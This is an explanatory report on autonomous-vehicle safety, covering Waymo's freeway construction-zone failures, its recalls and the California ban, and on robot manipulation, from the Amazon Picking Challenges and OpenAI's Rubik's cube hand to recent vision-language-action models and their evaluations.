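The model also covers only part of skilled driving. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that the attentive driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But a careful person might have approached the school more slowly. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

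On surface streets, Waymo clearly has a better crash record than the average driver and probably a better one than an attentive, ordinary driver. There is no good evidence on whether it beats the best human drivers. Even comparing it with taxi drivers is difficult, because no public source gives their crashes and mileage in enough detail.

### Remote help and limits on service

Waymo's cars still sometimes need help from remote staff. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. With that ratio, the cars must handle most situations by themselves, but the service can fail when many need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that the requests piled up and cars blocked the streets.

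Remote help is also less useful at high speed. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of the Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed travels 31 metres a second, so it may pass the hazard before a remote helper can respond.

Waymo's operational design domain is much larger than in 2020, when it served only part of the Phoenix area. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13. These areas are still a small part of the country, and the cities in Waymo's safety comparison get almost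 no snow.

Flooded roads are another weakness. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. A recall of a self-driving car is usually a software update, but Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on its service and change its maps. It also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 after cars entered flooded streets.

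School buses are a problem for driverless cars even in good weather. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo updated the software, but its cars kept passing stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place.

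### Freeways

Roadworks on German motorways defeated VaMP in 1995. Three decades later, they have twice forced Waymo off the freeways.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Most freeway miles are simple because traffic flows in one direction and there are rarely pedestrians. Difficult situations are rarer than in town, but the higher speed makes any collision more dangerous.

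NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the first failures. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

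Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone and police chased it. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Slade recalled that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips on 19 May and later recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could make them. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Every affected vehicle had the update by 29 June. NHTSA's recall report dates the first return to freeways to 25 June, while Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the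 service's return in late July.

Despite the update, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. In one case, on 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo changed its operating limits that day to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

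On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless rides and testing on the state's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to serve surface streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To end the ban, Waymo must convince the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual situations.

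Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, a problem that a software update had already addressed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* on 30 November that Waymo still had no final fix for this second problem. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

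Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents, so they would not raise its crash rates even if its safety comparison included freeways. Driving at speed past people working on the road is dangerous even when the car hits no one, so a crash record can miss a serious lack of skill. But a count of eleven incidents isn't enough to calculate how much worse the cars are than human drivers. That would also require the number of freeway miles the cars drove and how often human drivers make the same mistake.

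The May incidents also show a risk specific to fleets, which is that cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same set of cones, as seven did in one day. A shared fix can reach the whole fleet within two weeks, far faster than retraining thousands of human drivers. But it helps only if it also works for other unfamiliar cone layouts, and Waymo's first fix did not work reliably enough.

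### Cruise, Tesla and the Chinese operators

No other company has published a safety record as detailed as Waymo's. In 2023, Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. It used a benchmark developed with university researchers. IIHS later counted 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes but could not calculate a rate, because it had no mileage data for the company.

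One collision mattered more than these averages. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. A human driver would probably have realised she was under the car and stopped moving.

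California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, which Cruise denied. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise therefore ended partly because it lost trust, which does not show that its cars were worse than human drivers on average.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and started removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. It has reported 3.11 million miles for its driverless service. At the crash rates Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, average drivers would be expected to have about ten injury crashes over that distance but only 0.5 serious-injury crashes, so even a record with no serious injuries would show almost nothing about how Tesla's cars compare with human drivers.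 The crashes in Tesla's early federal filings mostly happened at low speeds, but the company kept its descriptions of them confidential, so outsiders could not judge what went wrong. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all run driverless taxis. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, rivals Waymo's in size, with more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, according to the company. In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said its cars had one airbag deployment for every 10.14 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 if only airbags in its own cars are counted, and 0.29 if airbags in any vehicle involved are counted. Baidu's rate could be better or worse than Waymo's,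 depending on whose airbags it includes, and the roads and traffic also differ.

Chinese operators have had trouble with roadworks too. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was not hurt.

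## Robot hands before foundation models

A self-driving car has to avoid touching things, while a robot hand has to touch them in the right places with the right force. Between 2015 and 2021, robots learned to pick up many kinds of objects, and one robot hand learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, but they were still slower and much less reliable than people. Developers built each of these systems for one kind of task. Robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on data from many robots, tasks or human recordings and then adapted to particular jobs, came later.

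### What handling an object requires

Dexterous manipulation is the skilled handling of objects, such as turning a key or shifting a pen in the fingers. It involves four problems:

- Estimating position: the robot has to work out where the object is and which way it faces, often while its own fingers hide part of it.
- Choosing contacts: it has to decide where to touch the object, since many pairs of points on a mug give no secure grip.
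- Controlling force: too little force drops the object, and too much crushes it or pushes it away.
- Recovering from slips: the robot has to detect that the object has moved and adjust its grip before the object falls.

The right grip force depends on friction, which a camera cannot measure. If two fingers pinch an object of weight *W* from opposite sides, each must press with a force of at least *W*/(2*μ*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. A 200-gram cup weighs about 2 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 2 newtons if *μ* is 0.5. If the cup is wet and *μ* falls to 0.25, the minimum rises to 4 newtons, which might be enough to crush a paper cup.

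Contact is hard to simulate because small errors have large effects. A fingertip misplaced by a millimetre may miss the object or knock it over. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes such problems in a simulator used at OpenAI. The simulator treated soft fingertips as rigid and left out the tendons that move the real hand's joints. On the real hand, an object's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The team also chose not to use the hand's touch sensors, because their readings varied with air pressure and temperature in ways that would have been hard to simulate.

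A factory arm that repeats one motion avoids most of these problems. Engineers put each part in the same place, shape the gripper to fit it and program the path in advance, so the arm doesn't have to find the part or decide how to hold it. Such machines can be much faster than people. In 2018 a purpose-built robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) solved a Rubik's cube in 0.38 seconds (Wiltz, 2019, *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*), but it could not have picked up a mug. A test of dexterity has to include objects or positions that the engineers did not arrange beforehand.

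### The Amazon Picking Challenges

When Amazon started a yearly contest for product-picking robots in 2015, its warehouses used robots to move shelves, but people took the products off the shelves. The contest ran until 2017. In the first one, each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve specified products from the bins of a warehouse shelf. The teams knew all the possible products in advance, but not how each one would lie or what would be next to it.

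The winning robot at the first Amazon Picking Challenge, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of the twelve items. According to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), the best robot worked at about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person doing a more complex version of the task handles about 400 an hour with very few errors.

In 2016 Amazon added a stowing task to its Picking Challenge, in which robots moved products from a container to a shelf. Team Delft, from the Netherlands, won with a robot that handled about 100 items an hour. The team estimated in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) that faster motions and processing could have raised its speed by about 50%, which would still have left it at well under half of human speed. They thought existing technology could handle stowing, at least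 for medium-sized products. But they considered handling diverse objects in cluttered spaces an open problem, because robots had done less well at picking from the shelf.

Amazon made the 2017 contest harder by showing teams some of the products only shortly before their run. The winner was Cartman, an Australian robot that moved its gripper along straight rails instead of using a jointed arm. In the final, it stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all 9 that Amazon had requested in 27 minutes, or about 51 items an hour. Team Delft's robot had been faster, but on an easier test.

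### Grasping learned from real and synthetic attempts

Most contest teams combined vision software with hand-written rules for grasping. Google's researchers instead tried to have robots learn grasping from their own attempts. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 800,000 grasp attempts, collected over two months using between 6 and 14 arms at a time.

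Each attempt gave the network camera images, a gripper movement and a record of whether the grasp succeeded. The network learned from these to predict how likely a movement was to end in a successful grasp. The robot used the network to compare possible movements and began the most promising one. It then took another picture and compared again, so it could correct its aim as it approached, even if an object had moved.

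In Google's own tests on objects that were not in the training data, the arms failed on about 18% of grasps, compared with about 34% when the robot chose a grasp from one picture and did not correct it. Even the lower rate was far worse than a person's. The data also covered only picking things up, so learning to pour, fold or assemble in the same way would have required another large set of attempts for each task.

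Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, avoided most physical data collection for *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) by generating 6.7 million examples in simulation. They placed thousands of 3D object models in random positions on a simulated table. Each example paired a synthetic depth image, which records the distance to every visible point, with a possible grasp. The team used the object's shape and the forces at the contact points to calculate how secure each grasp would be, without simulating the full lift. It then trained a network to predict the chance of success from the image alone.

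The team then ran more than 1,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The planner took 0.8 seconds to choose a grasp and succeeded 93% of the time on eight known objects with deliberately awkward shapes. On 40 new household objects, it classified 69 grasps as robust, and only one of them failed.

The 99% figure covers only grasps the planner was confident about, so it is not the success rate for everything the robot might be asked to pick up. The objects also lay apart, unlike those on Amazon's shelves. Dex-Net still showed that synthetic data can work well for grasping with a simple gripper, where the robot makes one decision and then closes its jaws. Turning an object within the hand is harder because the fingers repeatedly break and remake contact, and any error affects the next movement.

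### OpenAI's block-turning hand

OpenAI tried to train this harder skill entirely in simulation. It used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control.

The hand held a block on its palm and had to turn it to a target orientation. When it succeeded, it got a new target, and the test continued until it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations. Motion-capture cameras tracked markers on the fingertips, and either those cameras or three ordinary ones tracked the block.

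OpenAI trained the control network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. Training repeated four steps:

1. The simulator gave the network the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed.
2. The network chose how far to move each joint, about 12 times per simulated second.
3. The simulator calculated the result and a reward. The network gained reward for turning the block closer to the target, received 5 points for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the block.
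4. The training algorithm adjusted the network to make choices that had led to higher rewards more likely.

OpenAI gave the network no human demonstrations, but it developed several grips that people use, such as holding the block between two fingertips and pivoting it. The training computers generated about two years of simulated experience per hour.

A network trained in one simulation can exploit the simulation's inaccuracies and then fail on the real robot. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. To reduce it, Andrychowicz and colleagues used domain randomisation, which means training across many simulations with different properties. They wanted the network to treat the real world as one more variation, so they varied the masses of the block and the hand's parts from 50% to 150% of their standard values, and surface friction from 70% to 130%. They also added delays, sensor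 errors and small random pushes.

The network had a memory, so it could use its first few movements to adapt to the particular block and hand. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell with 80% accuracy from this memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

The results show how much the hand relied on both methods. In each case, the researchers made ten attempts on the physical hand, using motion capture to track the block:

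| Version of the system | Median rotations before failure |
|---|---|
| All randomisation, with memory | 13 |
| All randomisation, no memory | 3.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

The network needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in one fixed simulation, but about 100 years to reach the same level with everything randomised. Even after randomised training, it did worse on the real hand, with a median of 13 rotations compared with 50, the maximum, in simulation. Single attempts on the real hand ranged from 1 rotation to 50.

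The skill also transferred poorly to other shapes. The hand managed a median of 5 rotations in a row with an eight-sided prism, even after extra training, and only a few with a ball. It often broke during experiments. But controlling five fingers this well on a physical robot was new, and MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* quotes the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling recalling that she was "kind of amazed".

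### From a block to a Rubik's cube

OpenAI had been trying to get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube since May 2017. A cube is much harder to handle than a block because it has moving parts. The hand has to turn one face without moving the others, and a face that is slightly out of line can lock the faces next to it. The pieces also rub against each other and bend slightly, and these effects vary between cubes.

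Ordinary software, Kociemba's algorithm, calculated the moves needed to solve the puzzle, while neural networks tracked the cube and controlled the fingers. To keep the physical task manageable, the researchers had the hand turn only the top face. When the solution called for turning another face, the hand first flipped the whole cube to bring that face to the top.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomisation for this task. In the 2018 project, people had chosen the range of each property by hand. If the range was too narrow, the skill failed on the real robot, and if it was too wide, the network struggled to learn at all. The new method widened the ranges as the network improved:

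1. Each property, such as friction or the size of the cube, started at one fixed value based on measurements of the real equipment.
2. The program set one property to the upper or lower limit of its current range and chose the others at random from theirs.
3. It ran the network in that simulation and recorded how many moves succeeded.
4. After enough runs at that limit, it averaged the results. If the average was above a high threshold, it moved the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average was below a low threshold, it moved the limit back inwards.
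5. Meanwhile, the network continued to train on simulations drawn from the current ranges, so its task became harder as it improved.

The program drew the value of each property uniformly from a range and adjusted the range's upper and lower limits during training. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the width of the cube varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

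Akkaya and colleagues trained the cube network for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, well over a hundred times as much as the block network needed.

Randomisation was just as important for vision. Without it, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in real images. Training with randomisation raised the simulation error to about 7 degrees but cut the error in real images to about 8.

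Akkaya and colleagues retested the old block network on the hand and cameras, which they had modified since 2018. Its median fell from 13 rotations to 2. The best network trained with automatic randomisation reached 42 on the same task, without hand-tuning for the new equipment. These results were strong evidence that the automatic method transferred better and that the 2018 result had depended on careful adjustment to one set-up.

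### How often the hand succeeded

For the main cube test, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is physically as hard as solving it. The full sequence needed 26 turns and 17 flips, or 43 moves. A "half" success meant completing at least 22 moves. An attempt ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one move.

The team usually used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face, because tracking the faces by camera was difficult. It made ten attempts with each version:

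| Training of the control network | How the system tracked the faces | Half success | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen randomisation, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic randomisation, several months | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic randomisation, several months | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

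With two weeks of training and equal computing power, the automatic method averaged 3.8 successful moves and hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8. The automatic method reached the 60% and 20% success rates only after months of training on a larger scale.

These percentages are imprecise. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. The full test was also unusually hard, because almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns.

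The hand was better at single moves than these results suggest. If all moves were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 in a row would mean about 96% success per move. A 90% chance would require about 99.75% per move, or about one-fifteenth as many failures.

The hand could recover from some mistakes. When it turned the wrong face, it could usually turn it back, and when the cube slipped, it often changed its grip and tried again. It also made several moves when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were tied together, and when researchers poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The team had not trained the hand for these disturbances, but did not measure how much they lowered its success rate.

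### The dispute over the announcement

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019) presented the project as a step towards general-purpose robots. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called the post misleading. He objected that:

- existing software had solved the puzzle, so the network had learned only to handle the cube
- the hand succeeded on only 20% of the hardest scrambles
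- OpenAI had not shown that the skill extended to other objects
- OpenAI had used a cube with sensors and a modified hand

Marcus considered the work itself impressive but suggested that OpenAI should have described it as "manipulating" a cube. The Next Web reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, replied that OpenAI also had results without sensors in the cube, though they were weaker. Marcus said that the success rate on a fully scrambled cube without sensors was zero, which Zaremba denied.

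The published results support Marcus on that point, since the camera-only version failed all ten full attempts. It did complete two of the ten half attempts, so Zaremba was right that the system could work to some extent without sensors. OpenAI had also disclosed the role of Kociemba's algorithm in the post and the paper. But where it gave the 60% and 20% success rates in the post, it did not mention that they came from the cube with sensors.

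Computers could already solve the puzzle easily, and Liang and Kurenkov explain in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the project was about learning to control the hand. The objection about the puzzle therefore matters less for judging dexterity than Marcus's point about other objects. A person who can turn a cube in one hand can also turn a bottle or a pair of scissors without months of new training, while OpenAI had shown the hand working with only a few shapes and had trained it for each one.

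### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI ended its robotics research in October 2020, but this became widely known only when Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast in 2021. His main reason was a lack of data. According to VentureBeat, he said this was holding back robotics, while OpenAI could make enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data. He had expected reinforcement learning on data the robots generated themselves to achieve a great deal. He had since come to believe that pretraining, in which a network first learns general patterns from a large body of existing data, gave "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

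An OpenAI spokesperson similarly said that other approaches, such as learning from human feedback, led to faster progress. VentureBeat also pointed to commercial pressure, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI's language models already had paying customers.

Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, so the closure does not show that the method had reached its limit. Some of the delay may have come from researchers moving to other problems, as with draughts after 1962. Wodecki (2024) reported in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* that OpenAI had begun hiring for robotics again that year.

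### People and robots around 2021

People were still far ahead of robot hands when the closure of OpenAI's robotics team became public. The fastest winner of Amazon's contests had worked at about a quarter of human speed. The one-handed record for solving a Rubik's cube was 6.82 seconds. OpenAI's hand took about 4 seconds per flip in simulation, so the 17 flips in its hardest test would have taken more than a minute, not counting the turns of the cube's faces. It also usually failed before finishing the test. Most people can't solve a cube with one hand either, but they can turn its faces without dropping it.

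Researchers had no agreed way to measure the gap between robot and human dexterity in general. OpenAI gave no human score for its block test. *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube* (2022) says that robotics groups had mostly used Rubik's cubes to demonstrate their own hardware and algorithms. This makes their results hard to compare.

*Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits of earlier systems for turning objects in the hand. Some could handle only particular objects with simple shapes, some moved slowly or through a limited range, and others needed expensive sensors or worked only in simulation. The researchers trained their controller in simulation, and it could turn new and complex shapes to any orientation using one ordinary depth camera, typically in about seven seconds. It could also work with the hand facing downwards, where any loss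 of grip drops the object. Chen and colleagues still considered many everyday skills, such as using tools outside a carefully arranged setting, beyond the robots of the time.

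## Whether robot foundation models are ending the manipulation stall

Developers can now teach one pretrained robot foundation model to fold boxes, pack phones or unscrew bottle caps with a few hours of robot data or less, instead of building a separate system for each task. One company reports a 99% success rate on some repetitive jobs at a fixed workstation. But robots still cannot reliably handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms straight away, as people can.

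### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the new systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output motor commands. Developers usually build one in four steps:

1. They start with a vision-language network, which has already learned from internet images and text to recognise objects and interpret instructions.
2. They attach an action generator, a smaller network that turns the first network's internal signals into movements.
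3. They train the combination on demonstrations. Each one pairs camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction with the movement that followed.
4. They fine-tune the model for a particular robot or task with more demonstrations, or let the robot practise and improve by reinforcement learning.

One recent example is π0.7, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an action generator with 860 million.

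The action generator produces movements in short sequences called action chunks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) tested a model that plans 16 time steps at ten steps a second. The robot carries out the first eight, then takes new pictures and plans again, so each plan guides it for 0.8 seconds. Planning ahead also helps the robot keep moving while the network computes. The humanoid robot in *Ψ0* (Wei, Jing and colleagues, 2026) needs about 0.16 seconds for each prediction and would move jerkily if it waited for every one.

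People often do the same task in different ways, which makes demonstrations hard to copy. If half of them reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that learns the average will drive the hand into the cup. Many developers avoid this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε*:

*A*(*τ*) = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* is between 0 and 1

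The network receives this mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps to reach a movement. Depending on the starting noise, that movement can take the left-hand route or the right-hand one, but it seldom takes the average of the two.

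### Where the demonstrations come from

Robotics groups have to record their own demonstrations because, as Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex*, there is no internet-sized collection of skilled hand movements. They use three main sources:

| Source | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely | It records the robot's own movements, so they need no translation | It is slow and expensive, and operators often cannot feel what the robot touches |
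| Hand-held or wearable devices | People can work without a robot and at closer to normal speed | They need special equipment |
| First-person video from a head-mounted camera | It is cheap and covers a huge variety of work | Software has to estimate where the fingers are, and the video does not record force |

The amount of training data varies enormously. Toyota's 2025 model learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, mostly from robots. The company Generalist says it has half a million hours, mainly from wearable devices. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims more than a million hours of first-person video.

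These hours are not equally useful. A video of a person's hand contains no robot commands, so developers have to convert it. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used software to locate 21 points on each hand and calculate the joint angles that would put a robot hand in a similar pose. Quality matters too. Wei and colleagues used only about 800 hours of human video and 30 hours of robot data, but they report a success rate more than 40% higher than that of rival models trained on over ten times as much. They ran that comparison themselves, on eight tasks with one type of robot.

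### From RT-2 to π0.7

Google DeepMind established the basic approach in July 2023 with RT-2, a vision-language network trained to output robot movements as text. In Google's tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had not been trained on web data. The web data helped the robot identify which object an instruction referred to, but did not teach it any new movements.

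Robot data was still scattered among laboratories that used different machines. Later in 2023, many of these laboratories pooled their recordings in Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million movements from 22 types of robot. Researchers could then test whether training on data from one robot improved another's performance.

Physical Intelligence released its first model, π0, in October 2024, which used flow matching to produce smoother movements. Its successor, π0.5, released in April 2025, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company released π\*0.6 in November 2025, which also learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, and said a robot running it had made espresso drinks for 13 hours in a day. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence added a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes.

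In March 2025, Google released Gemini Robotics, which applied the same approach to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google reported that the model could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations and could fold an origami fox after further fine-tuning.

Until 2026, robot foundation models could not do new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their own training unless developers fine-tuned them for the task, according to Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence. To address this in π0.7, the team labeled the training data in more detail. Each recording's labels give its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can learn from slow and failed attempts without copying them, because the operator can ask it for a fast, high-quality attempt with no mistakes. A separate image generator can also show the model how the scene should look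 a few moments later.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 makes espresso and folds laundry without fine-tuning, about as well as earlier models specialised for those tasks. It also folded T-shirts with a robot that had no laundry in its training data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded about 80% of the time, matching expert operators on their first attempts at controlling the same robot remotely. This is a fair test of how well the model controls an unfamiliar machine, but not of how it compares with a person folding a shirt by hand, which is much easier than folding one by remote control.

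The model's best-known new task was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), it succeeded 5% of the time without instructions on how to do the task and 95% of the time with human guidance. The robot needed a person to break the job into steps, and Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, said that failures sometimes came from people writing poor prompts. Exame also reports that the model could not make toast from a single command. Once a person has coached the robot through a task, Ai and colleagues can use the recorded coaching to train a second model that gives the step-by-step instructions, and the robot can then work alone. The Decoder reported doubts about how new the air-fryer task was to the model.

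### Controlled trials

An evaluator who knows which model a robot is running can unintentionally favour it, for example by putting the objects in an easier position. The Toyota Research Institute guarded against this in 1,800 trials on physical robots. Its evaluators did not know which model they were testing, the models ran in random order, and each had 50 attempts at each task. Before every attempt, the evaluator matched the objects to a picture laid over the camera view, so all the models started from nearly the same scene.

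Toyota compared its general model with models trained from scratch on one task each. Without fine-tuning, the general model was significantly worse in three of the eight comparisons on physical robots and significantly better in none. The team later found a data-processing error that may have contributed to these results. After fine-tuning, the general model was better overall.

Toyota then tried five long tasks that were not in the training data, including setting a breakfast table, slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The fine-tuned general model succeeded significantly more often than the single-task models at two of the five and completed significantly more of the steps at four. The single-task model never set the whole table, and the general model did better even when Toyota fine-tuned it on only 15% of the table-setting demonstrations.

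These trials are strong evidence that pretraining helps, but they do not measure how close robots are to human skill. Toyota did not time people or count their errors, and it aimed for tasks that the models would complete about half the time, because differences between models are easiest to detect at that success rate.

The fine-tuned model also failed in a way that no person would. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position. It did not freeze like this when Toyota changed the conditions, although the changes should have made the task harder.

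Toyota researchers followed this work with *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which compared 89 models. They started with 523 hours of demonstrations for the robot they were testing, added other kinds of data, and measured the effect in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 physical ones. Demonstrations from other types of robot and images paired with text both helped the robots with new tasks, changed surroundings and reworded instructions. But none of the added data made a significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions.

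Lin and colleagues trained their best model on all the useful kinds of data, then fine-tuned it with 200 demonstrations for each of three new tasks: packing a string bag, adding ingredients to soup and putting away clean dishes. The tasks averaged 13 steps and took about a minute and a half. Over 30 attempts at each, the model averaged 90.2% for task completion. This measure gives credit for unfinished work, so a robot that did 12 of 13 steps every time would score 92% without ever finishing a task.

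Without this fine-tuning, the model did worse on a simpler task, which was to pick up a named object from a table with six to eight objects and put it in the right place. The model averaged 69.4% completion on this task, which most adults would do almost perfectly.

Tests outside the developers' own laboratories are less common. RoboArena, a network of seven universities that began in 2025, has evaluators compare two models on the same type of robot without knowing which is which. This ranks the models against each other, but not against people. Stanford researchers organised the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household tasks in simulation. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Simulated robots may have different problems from real ones, but a low score on a fixed set of tasks is a useful check on demonstrations that companies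 choose themselves.

### Does more human video make better robots?

A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's error and the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Such laws helped language model developers predict the results of larger training runs. If similar laws hold in robotics, robot developers could estimate how much more data they need.

Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, looked for one in first-person video. They had 20,854 hours of it, showing 6,015 tasks in homes, shops and workshops. They trained models on amounts from about 1,000 to 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in recordings it had not trained on. The error *L* fell steadily with the amount of data *D*:

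*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

The formula from Zheng and colleagues makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. They define it in hours, but that would give an impossible negative error at 20,000 hours. With *D* in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested, and each doubling of the data cuts it by about 0.002. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the gains have to slow down before then, but they tested only five amounts of data, too few to tell where.

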